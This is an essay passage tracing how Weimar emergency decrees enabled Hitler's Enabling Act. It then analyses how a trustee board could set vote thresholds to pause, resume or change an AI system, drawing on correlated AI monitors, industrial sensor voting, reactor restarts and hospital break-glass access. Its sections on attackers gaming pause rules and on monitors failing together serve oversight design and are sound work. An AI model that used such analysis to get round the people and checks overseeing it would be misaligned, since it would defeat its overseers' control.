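This was the first time a president had used a decree to enact a bill that the Reichstag had voted down. The decree's legality was doubtful because the constitution required the budget to be passed by statute. The July 26 decree got around this by adopting the budget subject to a later statute. Archivportal-D, an online archive catalogue, lists a legal opinion from that month by the jurist Carl Schmitt on whether Article 48 could replace finance laws.

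The deficit was growing, so the government could argue that it had to act. But it had made no serious attempt to bargain with the Social Democrats, the largest party, whose 153 seats would have given it a majority. Brüning treated parliament's rejection of his terms as if it were an inability to decide.

The election made a majority much harder to form. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 and the Communists from 54 to 77. The parties of the coalition that had collapsed in March now held 280 of 577 seats, nine short of a majority. Before the dissolution, a government could have returned to ordinary legislation by making a deal with those parties, but now it would have needed another partner as well.

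### Why a majority tolerated the decrees

The Reichstag met less and less often, and decrees took the place of laws.

| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Article 48 decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

The decree counts are approximate. Some historians give 66 for 1932, while the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*, the parliamentary index for 1930–32, lists 42 for 1931. The index also shows that the decrees had come to cover ordinary subjects. Hindenburg used Article 48 to close the banks during the crisis of July 1931, but also to tax brandy, secure fertilizer for the spring planting and regulate the screening of foreign films. In March 1932 he used it to authorize three months of national revenue and spending.

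The Reichstag could have annulled any of these decrees. Communists, Nazis and the right-wing German National People's Party repeatedly proposed this but were outvoted. An attempt to annul the big finance decree of December 1930 failed by 292 votes to 254. In October 1931 the Reichstag voted 334 to 233 against annulling a decree issued that June, which had already been in force for four months because the Reichstag had been in recess.

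Brüning could govern without a majority for his policies because a decree, unlike a law, stayed in force unless a majority voted to annul it. After the 1930 election, the Nazis, Communists and Nationalists held 225 of the 577 seats and could not annul a decree without the Social Democrats, who disliked the decrees but would not help to overturn them. The Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg's *Die Endphase der Weimarer Republik*, a set of school materials, contrasts this with July 1930, when the Social Democrats had led the successful vote for annulment.

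The Social Democrats had good reasons to tolerate Brüning's decrees. They feared that dissolving the Reichstag again would bring in still more Nazis. They also governed Prussia, a state with about three-fifths of Germany's people and its largest police force, in coalition with Brüning's own party, and they might lose it if they brought him down. Decrees also spared them from voting for cuts to wages and benefits, although this meant that nobody had to build a majority for an alternative. Each decision to tolerate a decree was sensible on its own, but together these decisions left Brüning dependent on the president's goodwill.

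Hindenburg withdrew that goodwill at the end of May 1932. The next chancellor, Franz von Papen, had almost no support in parliament, so the Reichstag could easily have formed a majority to annul his decrees. Hindenburg dissolved it on June 4, before it could act. In the election of July 31, the Nazis and Communists together won more than half the seats, enough to block any government, but they had no prospect of forming one together.

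The new Reichstag first met on August 30. On September 12 the Communist deputy Ernst Torgler moved to annul Papen's latest economic decree and to withdraw confidence from his cabinet. Papen held up a dissolution order, but Hermann Göring, the Nazi who presided over the chamber, pretended not to see it and let the vote go ahead. More than 500 deputies voted against Papen and fewer than 50 for him. Hindenburg nevertheless treated the dissolution as valid and the vote as void. In the order, he openly justified the dissolution by the danger that the Reichstag would demand the decree's repeal. The next Reichstag did not meet until December 6, so Germany had no parliament able to sit for all but two weeks between June 4 and that day.

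One limit that did hold was Article 25's requirement to hold an election within 60 days of dissolving the Reichstag. Papen and his successor, Kurt von Schleicher, both considered a dissolution with the election postponed past that deadline, but in January 1933 Hindenburg refused to do this for Schleicher. A 60-day limit is much harder to dispute than a phrase like "seriously disturbed". Hindenburg's refusal did not restore parliamentary government, however. On January 30 he made Hitler chancellor in a coalition with the Nationalists, and two days later he dissolved the Reichstag for him. Some historians have since argued that illegally delaying the election under Schleicher would have been the lesser evil.

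### The takeover of Prussia

By then an emergency decree had already removed Prussia's government. Shortly before the state election of April 1932, the outgoing parliament had changed its rules so that nobody could become premier without an absolute majority. The election gave the Nazis and Communists a combined majority in that parliament too. Neither would support the other, so no candidate could get an absolute majority, and the Social Democrat Otto Braun and his ministers stayed on as caretakers. The rule kept the Nazis out of government but left Braun's ministry with little authority.

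In June, Papen's cabinet lifted Brüning's ban on the Nazis' paramilitary wing, the SA, and street fighting became deadlier. On July 17 a Nazi march through a working-class part of Altona, a Prussian city next to Hamburg, ended in a gun battle that killed 18 people. Three days later Papen removed Braun's government and took charge of Prussia as Reich commissioner, using an undated decree that Hindenburg had signed several days before the shooting. Papen's cabinet justified the takeover by citing violence that it had helped cause by lifting the SA ban.

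Braun's ministers went to the State Court, which handled disputes between the states and the national government, rather than calling out the police or a general strike. The court refused to suspend the takeover while it considered the case, and ruled on October 25, more than three months after the takeover. It found no proof that Prussia had failed in its duties, so the paragraph about disobedient states did not apply. But it accepted that public order had been in danger and let the commissioners keep running the administration for the time being. Braun's government could keep its title and represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states.

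The ruling left Prussia with two governments, and Papen's controlled the police. The constitution required the president to carry out the court's judgments, so Braun depended on Hindenburg, who had signed the decree, to enforce the ruling against it. On February 6, 1933, Hindenburg used another emergency decree to give the commissioners the powers the court had reserved for Braun.

Hitler's government inherited all of this. Göring took over Prussia's interior ministry as soon as Hitler became chancellor, and in February he enrolled tens of thousands of SA men and other paramilitaries as auxiliary police.

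### From the Reichstag fire to the Enabling Act

On February 27, six days before the election Hitler had called, the Reichstag building burned. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reichstag Fire Decree* identifies the arsonist as Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutch militant. Historians have long disputed whether he acted alone. The Nazis announced that a Communist uprising had begun, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48.

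The stated purpose of the *Reichstag Fire Decree* (1933), reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, was defense against "Communist acts of violence", but the decree suspended all seven of the basic rights for everyone "until further notice". It also let the national government take over the powers of any state that failed to restore order. The president had first judged that there was an emergency, and Hitler's cabinet could then decide which states were failing. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

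The police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats. Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9 percent of the vote on March 5. Together with the Nationalists, they held 341 of 647 seats, enough to pass ordinary laws but far short of the two-thirds needed to change the constitution.

The cabinet had been working on that problem since its first day. According to the minutes in Morsey, the Nationalist leader, Alfred Hugenberg, argued on January 30 for suppressing the Communist Party so that the Reichstag could pass an enabling act. Hitler feared that a ban would set off a general strike. The fire decree let him remove the Communist deputies without banning their party. On March 7 he told the cabinet that the deputies would not appear in the Reichstag because they were in custody.

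Amending the constitution required two-thirds of the deputies to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote yes. On March 15 the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, told the cabinet that 432 deputies had to be present if the 81 Communists counted as members, but only 378 if they did not. Göring added that the government could, if necessary, eject some Social Democrats from the chamber.

Several parties could still have stopped the law by walking out. The Nazis and Nationalists therefore had the Reichstag change its rules to count deputies who stayed away without a valid excuse as present. The change proved unnecessary. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 94 attended and voted no, while the others were in custody or had fled.

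To test whether the arrests decided the result, suppose that every deputy who was free to attend had done so, and that both left-wing parties and the Centre Party had voted no. The other parties together held 373 seats.

| Deputies able to vote | Yes votes needed | Yes votes without the Centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 647 | 432 | 373 | Fails by 59 |
| 566, without the Communists | 378 | 373 | Fails by 5 |
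| 540, also without 26 Social Democrats | 360 | 373 | Passes with 13 to spare |

In a full Reichstag, the Centre's 73 deputies could have defeated the law by voting with the left. After the arrests, they would also have needed other deputies, most likely the 19 from their Bavarian sister party. With the Centre and all the smaller parties in favour, the law would have passed by 446 votes to 201 even if every Communist and Social Democrat had been present, because the left was 15 seats short of a blocking minority. The arrests weakened the Centre's bargaining position, but Hitler still wanted its votes, partly because they would make the law look respectable abroad.

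The government applied pressure and made promises. At the cabinet meeting of March 7, Göring proposed telling the Centre that it would lose all its people in the civil service if it voted no. Hitler assured the party's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, that the president's rights would remain intact and that he would leave schools and churches alone. On March 22 the Centre deputy Eugen Bolz wrote to his wife that the predicament would probably force the party to agree. A Bavarian deputy told his own wife that voting for the law would be like signing the Reichstag's death warrant, and that Hitler would use force if he did not get consent.

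The law also needed the Reichsrat's approval. Hindenburg's chief of staff, Otto Meissner, warned the cabinet on March 15 that the law might meet difficulties there. But Braun no longer controlled Prussia's votes, and since the election the cabinet had used the fire decree to install commissioners in other states. The Reichsrat raised no objection. The historian Richard J. Evans considers its approval irregular because the states were no longer properly represented.

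On March 23 the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, with SA men lining the hall. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda chief, wrote in his diary that the Nazis were now masters of the country under the constitution too.

The new law let the cabinet pass statutes by itself, including ones that departed from the constitution. The chancellor signed them instead of the president. In a cabinet meeting a week before the vote, Meissner had volunteered that Hindenburg would not insist on a role. The act protected the existence of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, but the government abolished the Reichsrat in 1934. The act was also due to expire on April 1, 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the "present" one. Centre deputies had wanted to define the present government, but the final text had no definition, and the act stayed in force when Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933.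 A Reichstag made up of Nazis extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by his own decree in 1943.

Article 48 alone could not have given Hitler this power, because the Reichstag could still annul decrees and the constitution still bound the cabinet. His government used emergency powers to decide which deputies could attend and who spoke for the states. It then obtained a permanent change under the ordinary two-thirds rule, which protects a constitution only if the people seeking the change cannot choose who votes. Bracher, whom Morsey quotes, called the result a "pseudo-parliamentary legalization of the dictatorship".

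### Cause, symptom or rescue?

Since the 1950s historians have disagreed over how much to blame Article 48. Karl Dietrich Bracher saw the turn to presidential government in 1930 as the start of the republic's dissolution, because Hindenburg's circle chose it while other options remained. Werner Conze thought the parties had already lost the ability to govern, and that Brüning was trying to cope with their failure. Andreas Rödder likewise traces the presidential cabinets to doubts about parliamentary government that spread after years of impasse.

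Bracher's reading fits July 1930 better. A majority of about 300 seats was possible, but Hindenburg's promise to Brüning gave the chancellor less reason to seek it. The Nazis had 12 deputies, and the Reichstag could have sat until 1932. Conze's reading is stronger for the summer of 1932, when two parties that wanted to destroy the republic held more than half the seats. No wording of Article 48 could have turned them into a government. But that parliament was partly a result of the 1930 dissolution.

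It is hard to know how large that effect was. If Brüning had compromised and the Reichstag had served its full term, the next election would have fallen in the spring of 1932, with around six million people out of work. The Nazis might have won just as many seats, or they might have grown more slowly without the publicity and money that came with 107 deputies. The slump, the president's hostility to parliament and the rise of a violent mass movement all came at about the same time, and one country's history is not enough to separate their effects. Weimar is also a poor guide to how often emergency powers end this way, because most constitutions contain such powers and people remember this case for its catastrophic end.

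There is also a case that Article 48 saved the republic in 1923. Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist who studied emergency government in the 1940s, credited it with helping the republic survive its early crises. A president facing a putsch could hardly wait for a bill to go through three readings. But Article 48 was only part of the reason the republic survived. The cabinet used an enabling act, passed by a two-thirds majority of the Reichstag, to create the new currency that ended the inflation. The army was also willing to obey Ebert, at least against the left. He sent troops to Saxony that autumn, but not to Bavaria when its right-wing government defied Berlin.

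Article 48 had the same text in 1923 and 1932, so the text alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Ebert mostly used the power on behalf of a parliament that wanted to survive, whereas from 1930 on Hindenburg used it to keep governments in office that parliament had not chosen. But a better text could have made Hindenburg's use harder. A ban on dissolving the Reichstag during an emergency would have kept the vote of July 18, 1930, in effect. An automatic end date would have forced Brüning to find a majority for each decree instead of relying on the Social Democrats to tolerate it. West Germany's drafters chose a different remedy in Article 81 of the Basic Law, which does not leave the decision to one person.

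It is more doubtful whether such rules would have stopped Hitler. The Nazis had used another route in March 1930, when Frick, as a minister in the state of Thuringia, got an enabling act through its parliament by a simple majority. In August 1932 Goebbels noted in his diary that if the Reichstag refused Hitler an enabling act, they would send it home. By 1933 they also had the SA. Without Article 48 they would probably have had to break the law openly, and police officers, judges and civil servants would have had to decide whether to go along. Because the fire decree carried Hindenburg's signature and cited the constitution, officials could follow it and tell themselves they were obeying the law.

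## Making it easier to pause than to change

Under Article 48, Hindenburg could use the same procedure to close the banks during a crisis or to enact a budget that the Reichstag had rejected. A rule with asymmetric thresholds instead sets a low approval threshold for a pause, which stops something without altering it, and a high one for a change. For example, any two of the nine trustees might be able to pause their AI system, while changing its rules would still take seven.

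Pausing the system should be easier than changing it because a mistaken pause usually does less harm. If two trustees pause the system for no good reason, the others can look into it and switch the system back on, and users lose a few hours of service. If two trustees could remove a safeguard, the system might leak patient records before anyone noticed, and restoring the safeguard would not retrieve them. A pause also leaves the board free to approve a change the next day. And the power to pause is less useful to most attackers, since someone who controls two trustees can interrupt the system but not redirect it.

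However, a pause is not always safer than a change. Restoring last week's version of a program is a change but is usually easy to undo, while pausing a ventilator can kill the patient. A pause also does not help six trustees who want a new rule but cannot find a seventh vote. A low pause threshold helps when the danger comes from letting the system run while the board seeks seven votes.

### Missed emergencies and false stops

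A board misses an emergency when too few members vote to stop, and makes a false stop when enough of them do so although nothing is wrong. Let π be the share of occasions on which there is a real emergency, M the cost of missing one, and S the cost of a false stop. If a pause needs k votes, the expected loss per occasion is

L(k) = π × M × miss(k) + (1 − π) × S × false(k).

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for panels of AI models that accept or reject proposals, though in this section the proposal is to stop.

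Suppose each trustee notices a real emergency with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.02 when all is well. A trustee who is asleep counts as not noticing. Suppose also, for now, that they judge independently. Under a 7-of-9 rule, the board catches an emergency if seven, eight or nine trustees notice it:

36 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2² + 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8⁹ = 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134 = 0.738.

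It therefore misses about 26 percent of real emergencies. A 2-of-9 rule misses one only if a single trustee notices, or none:

9 × 0.8 × 0.2⁸ + 0.2⁹ = 0.0000184 + 0.0000005 = 0.0000189.

That is about 0.002 percent, or 1 in 53,000. The price is more false stops, which happen whenever at least two trustees raise a false alarm on the same occasion:

1 − 0.98⁹ − 9 × 0.02 × 0.98⁸ = 1 − 0.83375 − 0.15314 = 0.01311, or about 1.3 percent.

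The best threshold depends on the weight of missed emergencies relative to false stops, W = πM / ((1 − π)S). Here π is the probability of an emergency, M is the harm from missing one, and S is the harm from a false stop.

| Votes needed to pause | Emergencies missed | False stops | Best when W is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005% | 17% | above 8,300 |
| 2 | 0.002% | 1.3% | 42 to 8,300 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.22 to 42 |
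| 4 | 0.3% | 0.002% | 0.0011 to 0.22 |
| 7 | 26% | 1 in 22 billion | 1 in 6.8 billion to 1 in 35 million |

If one occasion in a hundred is a real emergency and missing it is 10,000 times as harmful as a false stop, W is about 101 and two votes is the best threshold. If missing it is only 1,000 times as harmful, W is about 10 and three votes is better. With one occasion a day, a two-vote rule produces almost five false stops a year, and a three-vote rule produces about one every four or five years.

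Nobody will know M and S precisely, but even large errors in both would not change the choice between two, three and four votes. Requiring seven votes to pause would make sense only if false stops weighed at least 35 million times as much as missed emergencies.

### When everyone watches the same screen

These figures make the low threshold look better than it is, because nine trustees rarely judge independently. Suppose they all rely on one monitoring screen. It fails to show 5 percent of emergencies, and on 1 percent of quiet occasions it shows a false alarm that convinces everybody. The trustees otherwise judge independently. Counting the screen's errors, each trustee still notices 80 percent of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of quiet occasions.

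| Votes needed to pause | Missed, independent | Missed, shared screen | False stops, independent | False stops, shared screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002% | 5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 5% | 0.06% | 1% |
| 7 | 26% | 20% | 1 in 22 billion | 1% |

The two-vote rule now misses more than 2,600 times as many emergencies as before. The seven-vote rule catches slightly more than before, because people watching the same screen tend to notice things together, but it still misses four times as many as the two-vote rule. It has also lost its main advantage, because one bad reading can now produce seven mistaken votes. Giving two or three trustees a different source of information, such as user complaints or the server logs, would help more than adjusting the threshold.

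Replacing the trustees with AI monitors would not avoid this problem. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Models from different families often erred on the same cases. The tendencies behind their votes had an average correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means no shared tendency and 1 means identical judgment. Repeated runs of one model were nearly identical. For monitors with a correlation of 0.6 and the same accuracy as the trustees, Li and Hai's statistical model implies that a two-vote rule would miss about 4 percent of emergencies and stop falsely about 4 percent of the time. Their tasks were benchmark questions, so the correlation among monitors watching a live system could be quite different.

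Their results also suggest first choosing the threshold based on the relative harm of the two errors, then allowing for correlation. The first correction produced about 82 percent of the total improvement over simple majority voting, and the second produced the rest.

The formula leaves out attackers, who raise false alarms deliberately. If each trustee has a one-in-ten chance of falling under an attacker's control, as assumed earlier, the attacker has a 23 percent chance of controlling at least two of the nine. A board that lets two members pause should therefore expect that someone hostile will sometimes be able to do it.

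### Voting logic in industrial safety systems

Engineers who protect refineries and chemical plants face the same choice with sensors. The safety system should close a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, but not when a sensor merely breaks. One rule, written 2oo3, requires two out of three sensors to signal a shutdown. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) advises choosing among such rules by how the equipment fails, how much safety the plant needs, and how often false shutdowns would occur and what they would cost.

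Suppose each sensor misses 1 percent of real emergencies and, separately, gives a false signal on 1 percent of quiet occasions.

| Rule for shutting down | Emergencies missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adding a second sensor that can stop the plant by itself makes missed emergencies far rarer but, as Instrumentation Tools' *1oo2 Voting Architecture* points out, doubles the rate of false trips. Requiring both sensors to agree does the reverse. Requiring any two of three sensors to agree improves on a single sensor in both respects, but it takes two more sensors.

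A k-of-n shutdown rule still works if n − k sensors fail to respond, and it tolerates k − 1 false signals. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that a k-of-n system for stopping is an (n − k + 1)-of-n system for avoiding false trips. When the sensors are replaced by voters, n − k + 1 is the size of a blocking minority. With nine trustees, a two-vote pause works with seven out of reach but tolerates only one false alarm. Raising the threshold to seven votes lets the rule tolerate six false alarms but only two absences.

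Different parts of one system can have different thresholds. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a pipeline protection system, any two of four pressure sensors can trigger a shutdown, and either of two valves can then close the pipe. The system requires two sensors because a false reading is fairly likely, but only one valve because by then the decision has been made and the worry is that a valve will stick.

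Safety engineers also calculate how much shared faults matter. Lundteigen and Rausand's approximation for false trips in a two-of-three system, counting only the sensors' own false signals, is

6 × [(1 − β)λ]² × T + βλ,

where λ is how often one sensor gives a false signal, T is the repair time, and β is the share of these faults that hit the sensors together. Take one false signal per sensor every ten years, a repair time of about nine hours, and a β of 5 percent. Separate faults would then coincide and trip the plant about once in 18,000 years, while shared faults would do so once in 200. So nearly all the remaining risk comes from whatever the three sensors have in common.

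### Stopping and restarting a nuclear reactor

Nuclear power plants are the clearest example of a system that is easier to stop than to restart. Automatic systems can shut a reactor down within seconds, and an operator who is unsure about its condition is supposed to be able to shut it down without fear of blame. DOE's *Authority to Operate Equipment* (1993), US government guidance for its own nuclear facilities, lets operators act in an emergency without prior approval as long as they promptly tell their supervisors.

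Restarting is harder, and how hard depends on why the reactor stopped. After an ordinary unplanned shutdown, the plant must work out what happened. In *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, told plants to review their procedures for doing this. In February of that year, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey had failed, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. Investigators then found that the system had also failed three days earlier. An operator had pushed the manual shutdown button at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so nobody noticed the failure, and the plant restarted with the fault unrepaired. Salem's owner afterward told the NRC that a senior shift supervisor would have to file a report on each unplanned shutdown before anyone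 requested authorization to restart.

If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, such as one on pressure or temperature, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* require the operator to shut it down, report the cause and the remedy, and keep it shut down until the NRC authorizes operation.

Such a stop can last years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the two Peach Bottom reactors in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The first restarted in May 1989 and the second that December, according to UCS's *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…*. Customers could get electricity from other plants, and the NRC gained nothing from keeping the reactors shut. On a board where the people who pause a system also vote on whether it may resume, users may have no substitute for the system, and those who paused it may gain from keeping it paused.

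Reactors also show that a system can remain dangerous after it is turned off. Their fuel keeps producing heat long after shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as intended, but melted down because the tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling systems.

### When pausing does harm

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, classes a false trip as a "safe failure" because the machine normally ends up in a safe state. But Lundteigen and Rausand point out that stopping and starting strain the equipment, that a start-up can be more dangerous than steady running, and that people lose confidence in a system that keeps raising false alarms. An airbag that goes off by mistake on the motorway can cause a crash. A related standard for the process industries requires engineers to specify a rate of false trips,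 but Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, finds that they are often preoccupied with missed emergencies and unfamiliar with the concept.

A pause does more harm when people depend more on the service. If the trustees' system answers patients' questions about symptoms, a pause on its first day would be a nuisance, but a pause after clinics have cut their phone lines could delay somebody's treatment. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns companies to plan for such a shutdown. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some American health systems now design the off switch for an AI tool before they launch it. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note that broader shutdowns tend to cause more collateral damage, and recommend looking for the least disruptive shutdown that will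 end the incident. For example, the trustees might switch off advice about medicines and leave appointment booking running.

Another way to limit the damage is to have a paused system switch to a fallback that has already been tested. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes this for software that runs traffic lights, buildings and power grids. For example, a paused traffic controller would return to fixed timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. In a simulation, this cut the median pedestrian wait from 90 seconds to 56 and added six seconds to the average driver's delay.

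Mushkani's power-grid simulation shows that a fallback can help some people and hurt others. Compared with the ordinary controller, the fallback left the total electricity shortage unchanged at 76.5 megawatt-hours but shifted 35.5 megawatt-hours of it from customers with medical or accessibility needs to everyone else. That was the aim, and probably a good one, but it means that two people who can choose when to invoke a fallback can also choose who is worse off.

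#### Pausing as a weapon

A pause does the most damage when a deadline is approaching. In 2019 Prime Minister Boris Johnson had Parliament suspended for five weeks shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union on October 31. Suspending Parliament between sessions is routine and changes no law, but this suspension would have taken up five of the eight weeks members had left to debate leaving. The Supreme Court ruled it unlawful two weeks after it began, and Parliament returned the next day. If the court had taken three months, as the State Court did over Prussia, its ruling would have come after the deadline.

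An attacker may also want the pause itself. If an AI system screens payments for fraud, switching it off either lets the fraud through or halts every payment. In a blockchain theft, a pause can trap both the thief and the users who are trying to withdraw their money.

A pause that applies to only one side transfers power to the other, as President Saied's suspension of Tunisia's parliament did. The same would happen on a smaller scale if two trustees could pause the team auditing the AI system while the team developing it carried on. A low threshold is therefore safer for stopping an activity than for stopping the people who check it.

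Finally, a group can use a pause to demand a change. Suppose three trustees can keep the system off, and they offer to let the service resume if the board removes a safeguard. With patients waiting, four of the other six might give in, and the change would pass with the required seven votes. The tactic does not always work. During the 35-day partial shutdown of the United States government in 2018–19, President Donald Trump refused to sign funding bills that left out $5.7 billion for a border wall, but he gave in without getting the money. Three weeks later he declared a national emergency to pay for the wall another way.

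### Who may end a pause

If two trustees can pause and seven must agree to resume, three can keep the system stopped for good. Two of them start the pause, and with the third refusing as well, only six votes are left to end it. The general formula has the same form as the one for manufactured deadlock. If p members can pause and r must agree to resume, the smallest group that can do both is

max(p, n − r + 1),

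which for the trustees is max(2, 3) = 3. The group does not have to invent an emergency or win an argument. It can simply keep saying that it is not yet satisfied.

Lowering r makes such a blockade harder, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to end a justified pause. One contributor to *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a discussion among blockchain developers, suggests letting any one member pause and any two resume, so that a single rogue member cannot keep the system stopped. But two rogue members could then restart it during an attack. The number of trustees needed to keep the system stopped and the number needed to restart it add up to ten, just as the approval threshold and the blocking minority do.

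Another option is to have the pause expire unless enough trustees vote to renew it.

| Resume rule | Trustees who can keep it stopped | Trustees who can get it restarted | If nobody can be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven must vote to resume | 3 | 7 | Stays stopped |
| Five must vote to resume | 5 | 5 | Stays stopped |
| Expires after three days, no renewal | None | None needed | Restarts |
| Expires unless five renew it | 5 | 5 | Restarts |
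| Expires unless seven renew it | 7 | 3 | Restarts |

When the threshold is five, requiring a vote to resume gives attackers the same opportunities as requiring a vote to renew the pause. However, absences prolong the pause if trustees must vote to resume, and end it if they must vote to renew. The choice should depend on which default does less harm. A reactor that has exceeded a safety limit should stay off until someone has examined it, while a booking service for clinics should probably restart unless trustees vote to renew the pause.

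Requiring broader approval for longer pauses lets a board act quickly without giving two people lasting control. In Mushkani's proposal, an operator can pause a city system for up to four hours, a designated city official for 72 hours, and a civic board for 30 days. The trustees could let two members order a three-day pause and require five to extend it to 30 days. Given the earlier odds of trustees being absent, the board would fall short of five votes far less often than it would fall short of seven.

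Expiry also makes the low threshold for starting a pause easier to justify. If a false stop does the same amount of harm each day, letting it run 100 times as long multiplies S by 100 and divides W by 100. If W was 101, it falls to about 1, and the best threshold rises from two votes to three.

#### Limits on repeated pauses

An expiry date does little if the same two trustees can start a new pause as soon as the old one ends. The obvious remedy is to limit repeats, but the effect depends on whether the limit applies to pairs or to individual trustees. Four rogue trustees can form six pairs, so if the charter lets each pair start one three-day pause every 90 days, they can stop the system for 18 days. Letting each trustee join only one pause in that time limits the same four to two pauses, or six days.

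A single limit for the whole board would be even stricter, but an attacker could exploit it by provoking a false alarm, waiting three days, and striking when nobody can pause. Raising the number of votes required with each use is safer. If the second pause within 90 days takes three votes and the third takes five, two rogue trustees can pause for only three days in that period. A board that has wasted its first pause can still stop a real attack, and its chance of missing one, assuming independence, rises only from 0.002 percent to 0.03 percent.

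Even this arrangement handles false alarms better than real emergencies. If nothing was wrong, the trustees can switch the system back on unchanged. If the system was leaking patient records, switching it back on would restart the leak unless it was repaired first, and a repair is a change that requires seven votes. Five trustees can keep renewing the pause, but three can still block the repair, leaving the others to choose between keeping the system off and running it with the leak.

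## Emergency access in computer systems and blockchains

An engineer who knows how to repair a leaking system may not have permission to change it. Many computer systems give that engineer break-glass access, which bypasses the normal permissions but leaves a log. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass, which anyone can break, though others will notice.

Break-glass access lets a person act in an emergency without prior approval, and the action is reviewed afterward. Because nobody else has to consent, a deadlock can't block access, but all protection against abuse depends on the review.

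### From request to review

Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at an emergency department, and the doctor on duty has no right to open her record because another clinic treats her. A typical system works like this:

1. The doctor requests the record, the system refuses, and he chooses an option marked "break glass".
2. He states a reason, either from a menu or in his own words.
3. The system gives him temporary permission, ideally for this patient only.
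4. It alerts somebody, such as the hospital's privacy officer.
5. It logs who opened the record, when, and what he read or changed.
6. It withdraws the permission after a set time.
7. A reviewer compares the log with the stated reason and decides whether the access was justified.

Designs differ in the safeguards they require. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a proposal for a medical card that patients carry, treats the stated reason, the automatic log and the later review as the essentials. In *The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper from a data security company, Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) would also have several people approve each request before the permission starts. They worry about emergency accounts that always keep high privileges, and cite a break-in at Microsoft that began with an old test account whose privileges nobody had withdrawn. Requiring several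 approvals protects against a stolen password, but it also brings back the original problem, because the approvers may be as hard to reach at three in the morning as the trustees.

An emergency login must also work when many other systems have failed. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, revised its break-glass procedures after two global outages in late 2025, when its own security systems kept some engineers from the tools they needed.

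### Optimistic security

The theory behind break-glass access dates from 1999, when Dean Povey, a computer scientist in Brisbane, proposed "optimistic security." Ordinary access control is pessimistic because it refuses anything not authorized in advance. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, pointed out that refusing has risks too. In his example, a user comes in early on the day of a deadline, finds that the printer settings have changed, and cannot find the administrator. Changing the settings back is a questionable action, one the user is not normally allowed to take but might have a good reason for. An optimistic system blocks only plainly dangerous actions. It allows questionable ones and lets the administrator judge them later.

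Povey assumed that users are mostly trustworthy, that they rarely need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair any damage. To make repair possible, he required every questionable action to come with a compensating action that would correct the data, such as restoring the old version of an edited file. He called the result a partially-formed transaction, because the system guarantees only that someone can undo the action, not that it was correct.

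He suggested using the approach in health care, where delay can do more harm than a mistake, and advised against it in accounting because of fraud. But compensating actions only help when someone has changed a record. An administrator can restore an altered prescription but can't make a curious colleague forget a diagnosis. When the emergency action is reading a record, the case for optimism depends on the other two assumptions, that staff are trustworthy and that they rarely break the glass.

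### How often hospital staff break the glass

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of an electronic record system shared by hospitals in central Norway. Staff could open the records of patients assigned to them, and could open other records as an exception by giving a reason. In a single month, 43 percent of roughly 12,000 users used the exception, opening the records of 54 percent of roughly 99,000 patients. That month's log recorded about 295,000 exceptional accesses, or around 55 for each person who used the exception. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the exceptions were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

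They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was too long and staff had often picked a ready-made reason or typed an uninformative one. At one minute per entry, reviewing a month's log would take about 4,900 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 30 people. A hospital that instead checked 1,000 of those entries at random would have a 1-in-295 chance of catching an employee who had looked up a neighbor once.

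Other hospital systems show a similar pattern. At one hospital, staff had to justify about 15 percent of 20.5 million accesses through a pop-up menu, and some may have chosen whichever answer took the fewest clicks. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, describes nurses habitually using an override that releases a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. The causes included queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the rules allowed. One suggested remedy was for doctors to write prescriptions on time.

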